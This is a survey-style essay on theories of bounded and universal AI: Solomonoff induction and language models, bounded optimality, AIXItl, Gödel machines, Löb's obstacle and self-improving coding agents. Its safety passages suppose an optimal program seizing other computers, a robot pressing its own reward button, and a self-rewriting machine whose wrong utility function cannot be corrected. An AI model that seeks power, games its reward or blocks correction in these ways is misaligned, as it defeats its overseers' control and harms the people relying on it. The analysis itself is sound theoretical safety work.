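Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol in a sequence by averaging over all programs that fit the sequence so far, giving shorter programs more weight, as AIXI does. Some researchers regard language models as practical approximations to it. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) disagree in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. Standard training rewards a model for matching the probabilities of the next token in its data. That objective does not refer to programs or their lengths, and more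 computing power only makes the match closer. They accept that a network could learn to search through programs, but argue that its training objective does not imply that it will.

Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters on streams of digits from a known class of programs, and compared them with a simple predictor that only counts how often each digit has occurred. A mixture that gives a predictor a weight of 0.1 assigns every sequence at least a tenth of the probability that the predictor does, so it can never fall more than log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, behind. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the counting predictor and the median model was 36.5 bits behind. Over 256 digits, the three models nearest the limit levelled off at 7 to 13 bits, while others fell further behind.

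The failure to stay within 3.3 bits is weak evidence, because that limit depends on giving the counting predictor a weight of 0.1. A universal mixture that gave it a weight of 2^(-13) could fall 13 bits behind. The models that kept losing ground are a bigger problem for the approximation view, since there is a fixed limit to how far a universal mixture can fall behind any given computable predictor. But 256 digits are too few to rule out a high limit. Zenil and colleagues also exclude the latest frontier systems, such as Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra, which they consider hybrids that also construct explicit models.

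Supporters of the approximation view can cite a construction by Wan and Mei that combines a trained language model with compressed texts to form programs. As the model's predictions improve, these programs get shorter and contribute more weight to the universal mixture. Zenil and colleagues accept the construction but object that it includes only some of the programs in the mixture, so treating it as close to the whole mixture requires a further assumption.

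*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) addresses a different gap in the earlier work. Solomonoff induction predicts a single sequence, whereas a language model learns from a large, unordered collection of texts. Young's ideal predictor therefore starts with weights over all universal machines and updates them on each text. The complexity of the texts' true source limits the predictor's total excess error relative to that source, so the average excess error shrinks to zero as the collection grows. This gives the approximation view a better ideal to compare language models with, but Young does not show that real models come close to it.

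Achille and Soatto's formula for the speed-up uses the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't depend on whether these resemble a universal mixture. The dispute does matter when they move from a real model to the ideal compressor to find the greatest possible speed-up.

### OpenAI's mathematics run

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, with results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 mathematics problems the model had tried. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 percent. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs.

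The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. Twenty million is about 2^24, so a blind search with that many steps could not run any program longer than about 24 bits, or three characters, for even one step. The model was therefore far from searching by brute force, and nearly all of the reduction in search must have come from what it had learned. This fits the theory's account of what training is for, but it does not test the formula, because nobody measured the information shared by the proofs and the training data.

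The costs also show why extra computing time substitutes poorly for learning. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier spent millions of dollars on computing for the Navier–Stokes problem. That is thousands of times the cost of an average result in the October run. If each extra bit doubles the search time, a budget 4,000 times larger makes up for only 12 missing bits.

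The run reveals little about how the model divides its effort, because OpenAI released prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten results. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) objected that outsiders could not tell whether the model wrote each proof in one attempt or went back and forth with the proof checker Lean. He concluded that nobody could say how well the method would work outside mathematics.

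Some evidence suggests that the search did not depend on a formal checker. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers an earlier set of results, reports that the model formalised its arguments in Lean only after finding them. In the October release, 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, so something other than a complete formal check, perhaps the model's own judgement, must have ended the search for the rest. The theory's guarantees don't cover a search that stops this way.

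### Choosing experiments with limited computing time

An idea for training AI models may take hours of experiments to check, unlike a formal proof. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI systems choose such experiments. On each of eight research tasks, the system under test designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the system interpreted the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the systems with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits.

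The main measure was the computing time a system needed to match a given score. The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025 the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months, while their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months. This supports Achille and Soatto's advice to measure success per unit of time, because anyone looking only at final scores would have missed most of the recent acceleration.

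However, TasteVal counts the computing time that experiments use and doesn't limit thinking within its 120 hours, whereas Achille and Soatto's theory counts the time spent thinking. The benchmark therefore shows how far thinking can replace experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, it became about 1.38 times as efficient, at 53 percent higher total cost. The interval for that estimate, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so efficiency may not have improved. With the extra thinking, the model often predicted results and wrote down when it would abandon an experiment, much as the Pandora's box rule requires. Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, rarely abandoned an idea partway through.

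Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas. They had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions, and none contained a component missing from the existing literature. We would expect this if the speed-up came from information shared with past work. But none of the human experts' submissions contained such a component either, so the tasks may not have required one.

Hiding the scoring method on four tasks removed the ready-made checker. Efficiency fell by about half for Claude Opus 5.0 and slightly more for the older Opus 4.5, though with so few tasks neither drop was statistically significant. In almost every run, the systems built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, and its tests often predicted the real score poorly.

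## Bounded optimality: the best program for a given machine

A computer with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, so for any given task one of them does best, or several tie. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), proposed that AI should aim for such a program, which they called bounded-optimal. The running-time guarantees for Levin search and Hutter's algorithm ignore constant factors, but bounded optimality counts every step because a delay of one second can change an action's value. Bounded optimality also differs greatly from AIXI, which takes no account of its own computation, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out.

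### Judging programs instead of decisions

A perfectly rational chess player would always make the move with the highest expected score instantly, which no computer can do. A program can eventually find the right move by searching the game to the end, but Russell and Subramanian note that this may take 10^50 times too long, so the program would lose on time.

Another standard, metalevel rationality, applies to the thinking behind each move. The player must carry out whichever computations lead to the best move within the time limit. But identifying those computations also takes time, often more than choosing the move itself.

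Russell and Subramanian therefore evaluate the whole program. Let V(l, M, **E**) be the expected utility of what happens when machine M runs program l in an environment drawn from the class **E**, which comes with a probability for each environment. If L_M is the set of programs that M can run, a bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\mathrm{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in L_M} V(l,M,\mathbf{E}).$$

Perfect rationality maximises the same quantity over all rules for turning observations into actions, including rules that no program on M can follow in time. In the chess example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the best average results against human grandmasters under tournament rules, though nobody knows which.

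A bounded-optimal program can make bad moves, as long as no other program does better on average. *Defining Intelligence* (Russell, 2017) goes further and argues that the idea of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system, and that we can only ask which configuration of the system does best on average. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) instead suggests judging individual decisions relative to the information, time and resources available. This is closer to how people judge each other, but it leaves open what counts as a reasonable decision.

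### Sorting letters against the clock

Russell and Subramanian illustrate their proposal with a machine that reads postcodes and sorts letters into bins. It has several recognition procedures, each with a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward for following its answer. When the next letter arrives, the machine must act on its best answer so far.

If the deadline is known, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but the value of the result falls by c each second, the best program is the procedure with the highest quality minus c times its running time. If the deadline is uncertain, running several procedures in sequence can be better than running one.

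Suppose procedure A takes 2 seconds and has quality 0.2, B takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5, and C takes 7 seconds and has quality 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the first 10 seconds.

| Program | Expected quality |
|---|---|
| A | 0.16 |
| B | 0.25 |
| C | 0.21 |
| A, then B | 0.25 |
| A, then C | 0.21 |

C is the best procedure, but starting with it is a mistake because it meets its deadline only 30 percent of the time. In a simulation with 40 neural networks of different speeds, the best sequence of networks did about 7 percent better than the best single network on the same hardware when a letter arrived every ten seconds.

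The designer needs only estimates of each procedure's quality. If the learned procedures are within 0.02 of the best possible and the quality estimates are within 0.01 of the true values, the resulting program falls short of the optimum by at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04.

### Asymptotic bounded optimality

Finding the exact optimum is hopeless for most tasks, so Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker property. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n, and let kM be a version of M that is k times faster. Program l is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there are constants k and n₀ such that

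$$V^{*}(l,kM,n)\;\ge\;V^{*}(l',M,n)\qquad\text{for every program } l' \text{ and all } n>n_0 .$$

On a fast enough machine, l can match any competitor. The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time because the environment keeps changing while the program computes.

For ordinary problems, where only correct answers count and faster ones are better, asymptotic bounded optimality means being optimal up to a constant factor. Levin search almost qualifies when answers can be checked quickly, but its factor 2^(l(p)) depends on the competing program p, and the definition requires a single k for all competitors. If the machine's programs have at most L bits, a k of about 4·2^L would cover them all. For the chess computer, that k has about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an asymptotically bounded-optimal program unless k were enormous.

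### Doubling the deadline

The designer often doesn't know how the deadlines are distributed. Russell and Subramanian construct one program that is asymptotically bounded-optimal for every distribution, provided that a signal arrives at the deadline. It runs the best programs for known deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8, … time units in turn, and when the signal arrives, it acts on the best answer so far.

A machine four times as fast is enough to make up for the repeated runs. Suppose the deadline comes at time t, and let D be the first of the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, … that is at least t. Then D is less than 2t. On the original machine, the runs up to and including the one for D take at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + D units of time, which is less than 2D and so less than 4t. The faster machine completes them before time t. Its answer is at least as good as any the original machine could have produced by t, because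 the last run used the best program for a deadline no earlier than t. If the programs are only asymptotically bounded-optimal, the factor becomes 4 times the largest of their constants.

With procedures A, B and C and a time unit of one second, the best program does nothing for a deadline of 1 second, runs A for deadlines of 2 and 4 seconds, and runs C for a deadline of 8 seconds. On the original machine, C finishes after 11 seconds, which is always too late, so the expected quality is 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the best program. On the faster machine, A finishes after 0.5 seconds and C after 2.75 seconds, which raises the expected quality to 0.55.

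The factor of 4 arises for the same reason as in Levin search, except that the unknown there is the running time of the right program instead of the deadline. The deadline construction avoids Levin search's other factor, 2^(l(p)), only because somebody has already found the best program for each deadline. It also needs no checker, since it uses known qualities to choose among the answers.

If a result loses value the longer it takes but there is no deadline, the designer must also specify what quality is good enough for the program to stop. Russell and Subramanian do not cover deadlines that come without warning, such as when a rival publishes the same result first.

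### The value of a computation

A program could also decide at each moment what is worth computing next. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, assigned a utility to each step of a game-playing program's search. Their Othello program soundly beat a standard search that evaluated positions the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

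*Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the final decision if the agent does this computation and then continues optimally, minus the cost of all the computing involved. If the agent can do only one more computation, at cost c, the value is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \mu_i'\big]-\max_i \mu_i - c ,$$

where μ_i is the estimated utility of action i now and μ_i′ is the estimate afterwards.

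Suppose one action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another has an unknown success rate, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A simulated success would raise the estimate for the second action from 1/2 to 2/3, and a failure would lower it to 1/3, in which case the agent would choose the first action. The expected success rate after one simulation is the average of 2/3 and 1/2, or about 0.583. The simulation is therefore worth running if it uses resources worth less than 0.083 of a success.

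But an agent that looks only one step ahead can stop too early, as Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) explain in *Selecting Computations*. If the first action succeeds with probability 0.7, one simulation of the second cannot change the decision, because even a success raises the second action's estimated success probability only to 2/3. Two successes in a row, which have a one in three chance, would raise the estimate to 3/4. If each simulation reduces utility by 0.001, the agent should start simulating, but under the one-step rule it stops immediately.

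Hay and colleagues also show that the Pandora's box rule from the previous section can fail here. Under that rule, the player must open a box before taking its reward, whereas an agent can choose an action without simulating it first. In their example, one action is worth −1.5 or 1.5, another is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and finding out either value reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. If a third action is worth 0 for certain, the agent should start by examining the first action. If the third is worth 1, the agent should start with the second, a reversal that no rule giving each action a fixed index can produce.

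### Deciding how to decide

Calculating the exact value of a computation is itself a computation, and often a large one. Hay and colleagues' bound limits the best strategy to 207 simulations when the known success rate is 0.7 and the penalty is 0.001 per simulation. But an exact calculation has to consider more than 21,000 possible combinations of successes and failures up to that point. The agent could first work out whether the exact calculation is worthwhile, but that takes another calculation, whose value would also have to be calculated, and so on. Thorstad calls this the regress problem in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*.

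Bounded optimality stops the regress by counting time spent deciding what to think about as ordinary running time. A program that makes this decision badly has lower expected utility, and one that makes it by a crude rule may be the best available. The difficulty now falls on the designer, who has to find the best program.

Recent methods learn a rule in advance that takes little computation to apply. In *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) trained a controller that decides when a planning program should continue and when the agent should act. In their example, a robot crossing a radioactive site should stop to plan where radiation is low and keep moving where it is high. A one-step rule cannot account for the fact that planning a few metres further on will expose the robot to less radiation. The learned controller outperformed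 earlier methods on two families of problems, although it assumes that the planner has an accurate model of the environment.

*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes a language-model agent that explicitly decides which work is worth doing. Across three frontier models and four benchmarks, it did better than the matched alternative in every comparison at the main budgets. These results support the idea that agents should choose their computations, but they don't show that any of the learned rules is close to optimal.

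### Bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a standard that a learning agent can provably meet. The agent faces a sequence of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each. In one example, it can take a certain reward of 0.6 or bet on the 10^100th binary digit of π, which gives a reward of 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. Under standard decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which is probably infeasible. An agent that cannot predict such digits should learn to take the 0.6.

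Before each decision, the agent estimates the reward it will get. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational in this theory if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its actual rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. The rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

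The first condition rules out estimates that are too high, and the second rules out ones that are too low by forbidding the agent to keep rejecting a hypothesis that performs at least as well as promised.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent using an auction. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Suppose one hypothesis has plenty of wealth and recommends the certain 0.6, while another has a wealth of 0.7 and promises 1 for betting on π. The second wins by bidding all of its 0.7. If the digit is 0, it loses that wealth, and the first hypothesis wins the next auction. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, so even a bankrupt one eventually gets another test.

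The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. If it can efficiently identify an option that guarantees some reward, its average reward will in the limit be at least that high. If it is offered a bet that it lacks the computing power to predict, its average reward in the limit will also be at least the bet's average payoff.

These guarantees put no limit on how long learning takes. In one allowance scheme that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, hypothesis i receives 1/(n·i²) in round n. The tenth hypothesis would then need about 10^43 rounds to save enough for a bid of 1. With an allowance of 1/(√n·i²), which also satisfies their conditions, it would need about 2,600. Over those 2,600 rounds, however, the agent might overestimate its rewards by up to 0.06 per round on average, about 12 times the limit under the first scheme. The theory permits both schemes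 and doesn't rank them.

Logical induction, an earlier theory that partly inspired this one, assigns prices to unproved mathematical statements as if each were a stock, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) puts it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that logical induction has a similar gap, because it does not effectively estimate how much computation a task will need.

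Bounded optimality has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to universal search. A bounded-optimal program does as well as its machine allows from the first decision, but in general nobody knows how to construct one.

### What the definition implies for safety

A bounded-optimal program is only as safe as the utility function and the class of environments that define it. Suppose the mail sorter's utility function assigns 1 to a correctly sorted letter, 0 to a wrongly sorted one, and 0.3 to one set aside for a person. The best program will then use any procedure that is right more than 30 percent of the time rather than set the letter aside. If a wrongly sorted letter is really worth −9, because some letters contain medical results, the machine should use a procedure only if it is right more than 93 percent of the time. A faster machine would not fix this error, because the program would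 still be optimizing the wrong utility function.

The probabilities in **E** matter just as much, since a program with limited time has to leave something out. For example, a safety check might lower utility by 0.001 in every episode but prevent an accident that would lower it by 100. If **E** gives the accident a probability of one in a million, the check saves only 0.0001 on average, and the best program omits it. If the true probability is one in 10,000, the check would save 0.01 on average, ten times the utility lost by running it.

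The asymptotic version gives an even weaker guarantee, because it allows a program to need a faster machine to match its best competitor. If a braking program needs a machine four times as fast, it may not decide to brake until after the crash when it runs on the machine it has.

Bounded optimality alone doesn't imply dangerous exploration. A bounded-optimal program tries an unfamiliar action only if that raises its expected utility across **E**, so a program designed for environments with cliffs would take them into account. The inductive theory is riskier because if a hypothesis keeps promising a reward of 1 for driving a robot down the stairs, and the agent's own estimates stay lower, the agent has to keep testing it.

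Whether a bounded-optimal program seeks power also depends on **E** and the utility function. The definition fixes the machine that runs the program, but not what the program does to other machines. If **E** contains other computers the program can reach, and faster answers have higher utility, the best program may take over those computers. The inductive criterion concerns only the reward for the current decision, so it gives an agent no credit for gaining resources that would increase later rewards.

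It may also be hard to predict a bounded-optimal program's behavior by inspecting the program. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent, and the program need not contain a representation of it. They write that the details of optimal designs "may be rather arcane" and expect learning to play a large part in finding them.

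## AIXItl and the Gödel machine: agents that act on proofs

Hutter's fastest algorithm needs a formal description of the right answer. An agent in an unknown world has only rewards to guide it, and it has to choose among policies without trying them all. Schmidhuber points out in *Gödel Machines* (2003) that measuring even one policy's lifetime value would take the agent's whole life. AIXItl and the Gödel machine use proofs instead of such tests. AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, follows programs whose estimates of their own future reward are provably not too high. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its own code once it has proved the rewrite is worthwhile.

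### How AIXItl chooses an action

AIXI weighs every computable environment, which no program can do. Hutter first considers restricting AIXI's formula to environments that programs of at most l bits can simulate in t steps. Such an agent still has to work through every possible sequence of actions and observations. In chess, the theory would guarantee only that it outplays brute-force searchers limited to time t, which play very poorly.

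AIXItl searches through policies instead, an idea that Hutter outlined in 2000 in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*. In each cycle, a candidate program outputs an action and a claim, which is a number for the reward it will obtain if it stays in control. The agent has limits on program length (l), time per cycle (t) and proof length (L):

```
Setup, before the first action:
    go through all strings of up to L bits
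    if a string proves that program p never overstates its value,
        and p has at most l bits, keep p

In each cycle:
    run every kept program for at most t steps
        (if it doesn't finish in time, set its claim to 0)
    take the action of the program with the highest claim
    give the new observation and reward to all kept programs
```

The programs keep their working memory between cycles, so they don't have to start each decision from scratch.

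A program's value here is the total reward that AIXI would expect from it. After any history h, in any cycle k of a lifetime of m cycles, the claim w of program p must satisfy

$$w_k^{p}(h)\;\le\;V_k^{p}(h)=\sum_{q}2^{-l(q)}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m),$$

where the sum runs over all environments q that fit the history, and the r's are the rewards p would receive in q. Hutter calls such a program a *valid approximation*.

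No program can compute this value exactly, but lower bounds are easy to find. A program can simulate candidate environments for a fixed number of steps, add up the weighted rewards from those that fit the history, and ignore the rest. If rewards are never negative, leaving out environments can only lower the total, so the total is a valid claim. With enough time, such claims get arbitrarily close to the value of the best policy. Hutter therefore expects AIXItl to behave like AIXI, in some sense, as l, t and L grow without limit.

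### The sense in which AIXItl is best

Hutter proved that in every cycle, after every history, AIXItl's claim is at least as high as that of any program that respects the limits l and t and has a proof of validity of at most L bits. This follows directly from the way AIXItl picks programs. But the theorem compares claims, not rewards, as an example with four programs shows:

| Program | Expected reward | Claim | Proof of at most L bits? |
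|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 55 | Yes |
| B | 90 | 20 | Yes |
| C | 95 | 80 | No |
| D | 10 | 99 | No, the claim is false |

AIXItl follows A. B would earn more than A, but it can justify only a claim of 20. C's claim is true, but AIXItl discarded C during setup because the claim's proof is too long or doesn't exist. Without the proof requirement, AIXItl would follow D.

In practice, many of the best programs might be like C. A large neural network, for example, may act very well even though nobody can prove anything useful about its expected reward. Its designer could make it valid by setting its claim to 0, but AIXItl would then not use it whenever another program's claim was higher. Hutter doubts that a complex program could find good actions without some process of justifying them, but he concedes that turning this justification into a good estimate of reward may take too long.

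A claim also assumes that the program stays in control. Suppose A's claim drops from 55 to 5 in the next cycle because its estimate has become less precise, although its prospects are unchanged. A program with a claim of 10 then takes over, and AIXItl may collect far less than 55. Hutter mentions the related problem that a program can steer the world into a situation that only it can handle. In chess, for example, continuing another player's strategy is hard, so it's better to change players between games than during one.

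### The cost of a decision

At most 2^l programs have l bits or fewer, because each adds at least 2^(-l) to a sum that the Kraft inequality limits to 1. If all of them remain after the setup, a decision takes about t·2^l steps. With l = 20 and t = 1,000, that is about a billion steps, or roughly a second on an ordinary computer. With l = 100 and t = 1 billion, it is about 10^39 steps, which would take a computer performing 10^18 steps per second about 3,000 times the age of the universe.

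AIXItl uses program length only as a cut-off and gives all surviving programs equal time, whereas Levin search gives shorter programs more time. AIXItl never learns which programs are worth running, so a program that has claimed a value of 0 in every cycle gets as many steps as one that AIXItl has followed every time.

The setup usually takes far more computation than the decisions. As in Hutter's fastest algorithm, going through all proofs of up to L bits takes on the order of L²·2^L steps. For L = 100, this is about 10^34 steps, or 400 million years on the same fast computer. A useful proof must be much longer than 100 bits, because the statement it proves contains the whole program.

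Unlike that algorithm, AIXItl does nothing else until its proof search is complete. Schmidhuber imagines a world in which the best behavior is to press a lever over and over. A short proof might show that the agent would do better to abandon the setup and start pressing. AIXItl could not use this proof, because its procedure is fixed.

### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with a policy for acting in the world, which can be any existing learning method, and a proof searcher. It can overwrite the code of both. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function u. Usually u is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

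The searcher looks for rewrites together with proofs that they are worthwhile. To carry out a rewrite, the machine must first prove that

$$u(\text{switch at time } t_1)\;>\;u(\text{do not switch at time } t_1).$$

If it doesn't switch, the machine carries on as before and keeps searching for other rewrites. The time t₁ has to be slightly in the future because checking the proof and preparing the switch take time. After the switch, the new code may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

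Schmidhuber proved that any such rewrite is globally optimal, meaning that making it now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. For example, suppose a machine has 1,000 steps to live and earns 1 point per step. It considers rewrite A, which would earn 2 points per step but delete the proof searcher, so switching now would earn 2,000 points. If the searcher would find a rewrite that earns 3 points per step after another 100 steps, waiting would earn 100 + 2,700 = 2,800 points. The required statement is then false, so the searcher cannot prove it from true axioms. If finding the better rewrite would take 600 steps instead, waiting would earn only 600 + 1,200 = 1,800 points, and the machine should switch to A.

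A version of A that kept the searcher would do even better. With the other rewrite 100 steps away, it would earn 200 + 2,700 = 2,900 points. The utility of a switch depends on everything the new code does later, including further rewrites. Schmidhuber argues that the machine therefore does not need separate levels for learning, learning to learn and so on.

Under the theorem, a rewrite is "globally optimal" only relative to what the present searcher would go on to find, not to the best possible program. Rewriting also does not remove the limits of computation. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the program and its proof searcher as changing data within a single computation. A proof that a rewrite raises utility does not show that the machine can now solve problems beyond its resources.

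### Dividing time between acting and searching

Hutter's fastest algorithm always spends 20 percent of its time looking for a better program, however long the task. A Gödel machine may also start with a fixed split of time between its policy and its proof searcher, but Schmidhuber lists a rewrite that changes only this split. For example, a machine with ten steps left in its lifetime could gain almost nothing from further search, and a proof of this might be short. Of the constructions so far, the Gödel machine has the most sensible rule in principle for dividing effort, because its utility accounts for the time spent searching.

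The Gödel machine is hard to get started because it has to use its slow initial searcher to find a proof that a faster one would be better. The initial searcher runs a Levin search over *proof techniques*, which are programs that write proofs. This can be much faster than going through all strings, since a short program can write a long proof. But a technique of 20 instructions from a set of 64 gets only 64^(-20), or 2^(-120), of the time. Even if the fast computer above had been running since the Big Bang, it would not have completed one step of that technique. Schmidhuber suggests adding generally useful theorems to the axioms so that the machine doesn't have to prove them.

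### Poor axioms and wrong utility functions

If the axioms are too weak to prove that an improvement is useful, the machine will not make it, even with unlimited computing time. In the worst case, it never changes its initial policy. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) proposes going beyond this limit by moving to successors with a richer language and new purposes. But the old system cannot certify such a step, so the Gödel machine's guarantee would not cover it.

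False axioms are more dangerous. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning they don't lead to a contradiction. But for a rewrite to be an improvement in the real world, the relevant axioms must also be true. Suppose an engineer includes the axiom that falling never damages the robot. This need not contradict any other axiom. The machine may then prove that it should take the shortest route to the charger, which goes over the edge of a loading dock.

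A Gödel machine can add its observations to its theorems. If its axioms imply that the fall will cause no damage and it records damage, its theorems contradict each other. The machine could then "prove" anything, including that any rewrite is an improvement. Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic axioms help, because an axiom that damage is unlikely does not contradict an observation of damage.

A wrong utility function causes trouble even if all the other axioms are true. In one of Schmidhuber's example axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular bits of input both equal 1. Suppose an engineer connects these bits to a button that satisfied customers press. A robot that holds down the button itself earns 3 points in every cycle, so it may well be able to prove that this earns more than serving customers. Schmidhuber mentions a similar case, in which the task rewards repeating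 one pleasurable action forever. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, to repeat the action faster.

The machine can also rewrite its utility function, but only if it proves that the new function is better according to the old one. This prevents it from adopting a bogus function that assigns huge rewards for nothing. It also makes mistakes hard to correct, because replacing a wrong utility function with the right one will usually lower utility as measured by the wrong one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies Schmidhuber's theorem to a different self-improving program, in which the axioms and the utility function are read-only. Somebody still has to supply both, and the program's guarantee is relative to them.

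### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem for agents that build or become other agents. Yudkowsky's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, explains that they studied "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats. The most straightforward way to formalize such agents leads to a difficulty related to Gödel's theorems.

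Suppose a robot may act only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It cannot predict the successor's actions one by one, so it tries to prove in general that they will be safe. The successor will act only if T proves that the action is safe, but to conclude that the action is in fact safe, the robot must also prove in T that whatever T proves is true, which T cannot do.

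The reason is Löb's theorem. Let φ be any statement, such as "this action is safe". By the theorem, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if T can prove φ itself.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", and add to T the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged system can then prove that T does not prove φ. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because a contradiction in the enlarged system would give a proof of φ in T. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, so T proves φ.

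The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber expects that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile. But finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good. The machine will adopt them because of proofs in its own system, and it cannot prove in general that such proofs have true conclusions. A machine with a limited lifetime needs this guarantee only for proofs up to a certain length. T can prove this weaker claim for any given statement and length, but the obvious way is to check all proofs up to that length, whose number grows exponentially with the length.

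AIXItl avoids the problem because its proof procedure never changes, at the price of never improving.

### Replies to the obstacle

An agent could build a successor that uses a slightly weaker system, which the agent can prove reliable. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉, which can trust one that uses T₈. The tenth successor uses T₀ and cannot approve a successor of its own by this argument.

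Simply letting the agent trust its own system doesn't work either. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) showed that a naive version of self-trust allows an agent to put off an important task forever, which they call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day. Every morning it concludes that tomorrow's version of itself will make sure the button gets pressed, so it waits. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed.

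The most promising reply is to drop the requirement of certainty. An agent that is 99 percent confident in its successor's judgement can delegate a task worth 100 points for an expected value of 99, compared with 60 if it does the task badly itself. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not prove that such agents preserve their properties over time. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for expected-utility maximisers, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making any observations.

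This reply doesn't automatically solve the problem for the Gödel machine, which in its basic form uses probabilities to describe the world but still requires a proof before each rewrite. An agent that relies on confidence instead needs a good reason to be 99 percent confident, because if the true figure is 50 percent, delegating is the wrong choice.

### Testing instead of proving

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), there was no feasible implementation of the Gödel machine until powerful language-model agents appeared. These agents test their rewrites instead of proving that the rewrites help. The best-known example is the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues. It keeps an archive of coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and edit software. In each round it selects some agents as parents, and each parent edits its own code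 to produce a new agent. The system tests the new agents on a benchmark and adds those that still work to the archive.

The archive lets the search continue from agents that are not currently the best, in case their descendants turn out better. Unlike a Gödel machine, the system cannot change everything. The underlying language model and the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive are fixed, so any real improvement came from the code around the model.

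The main test was SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) gives results for the Darwin Gödel Machine and several related systems:

| System | Test | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Random subset of SWE-bench Verified | 17%, rising to 53% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Subset of SWE-bench, in stages | 20.0%, rising to 50.0% |
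| Huxley-Gödel Machine | SWE-Verified-60 | 56.7% |
| System by Liu and colleagues (2026) | SWE-Verified-60 | 78.3% |

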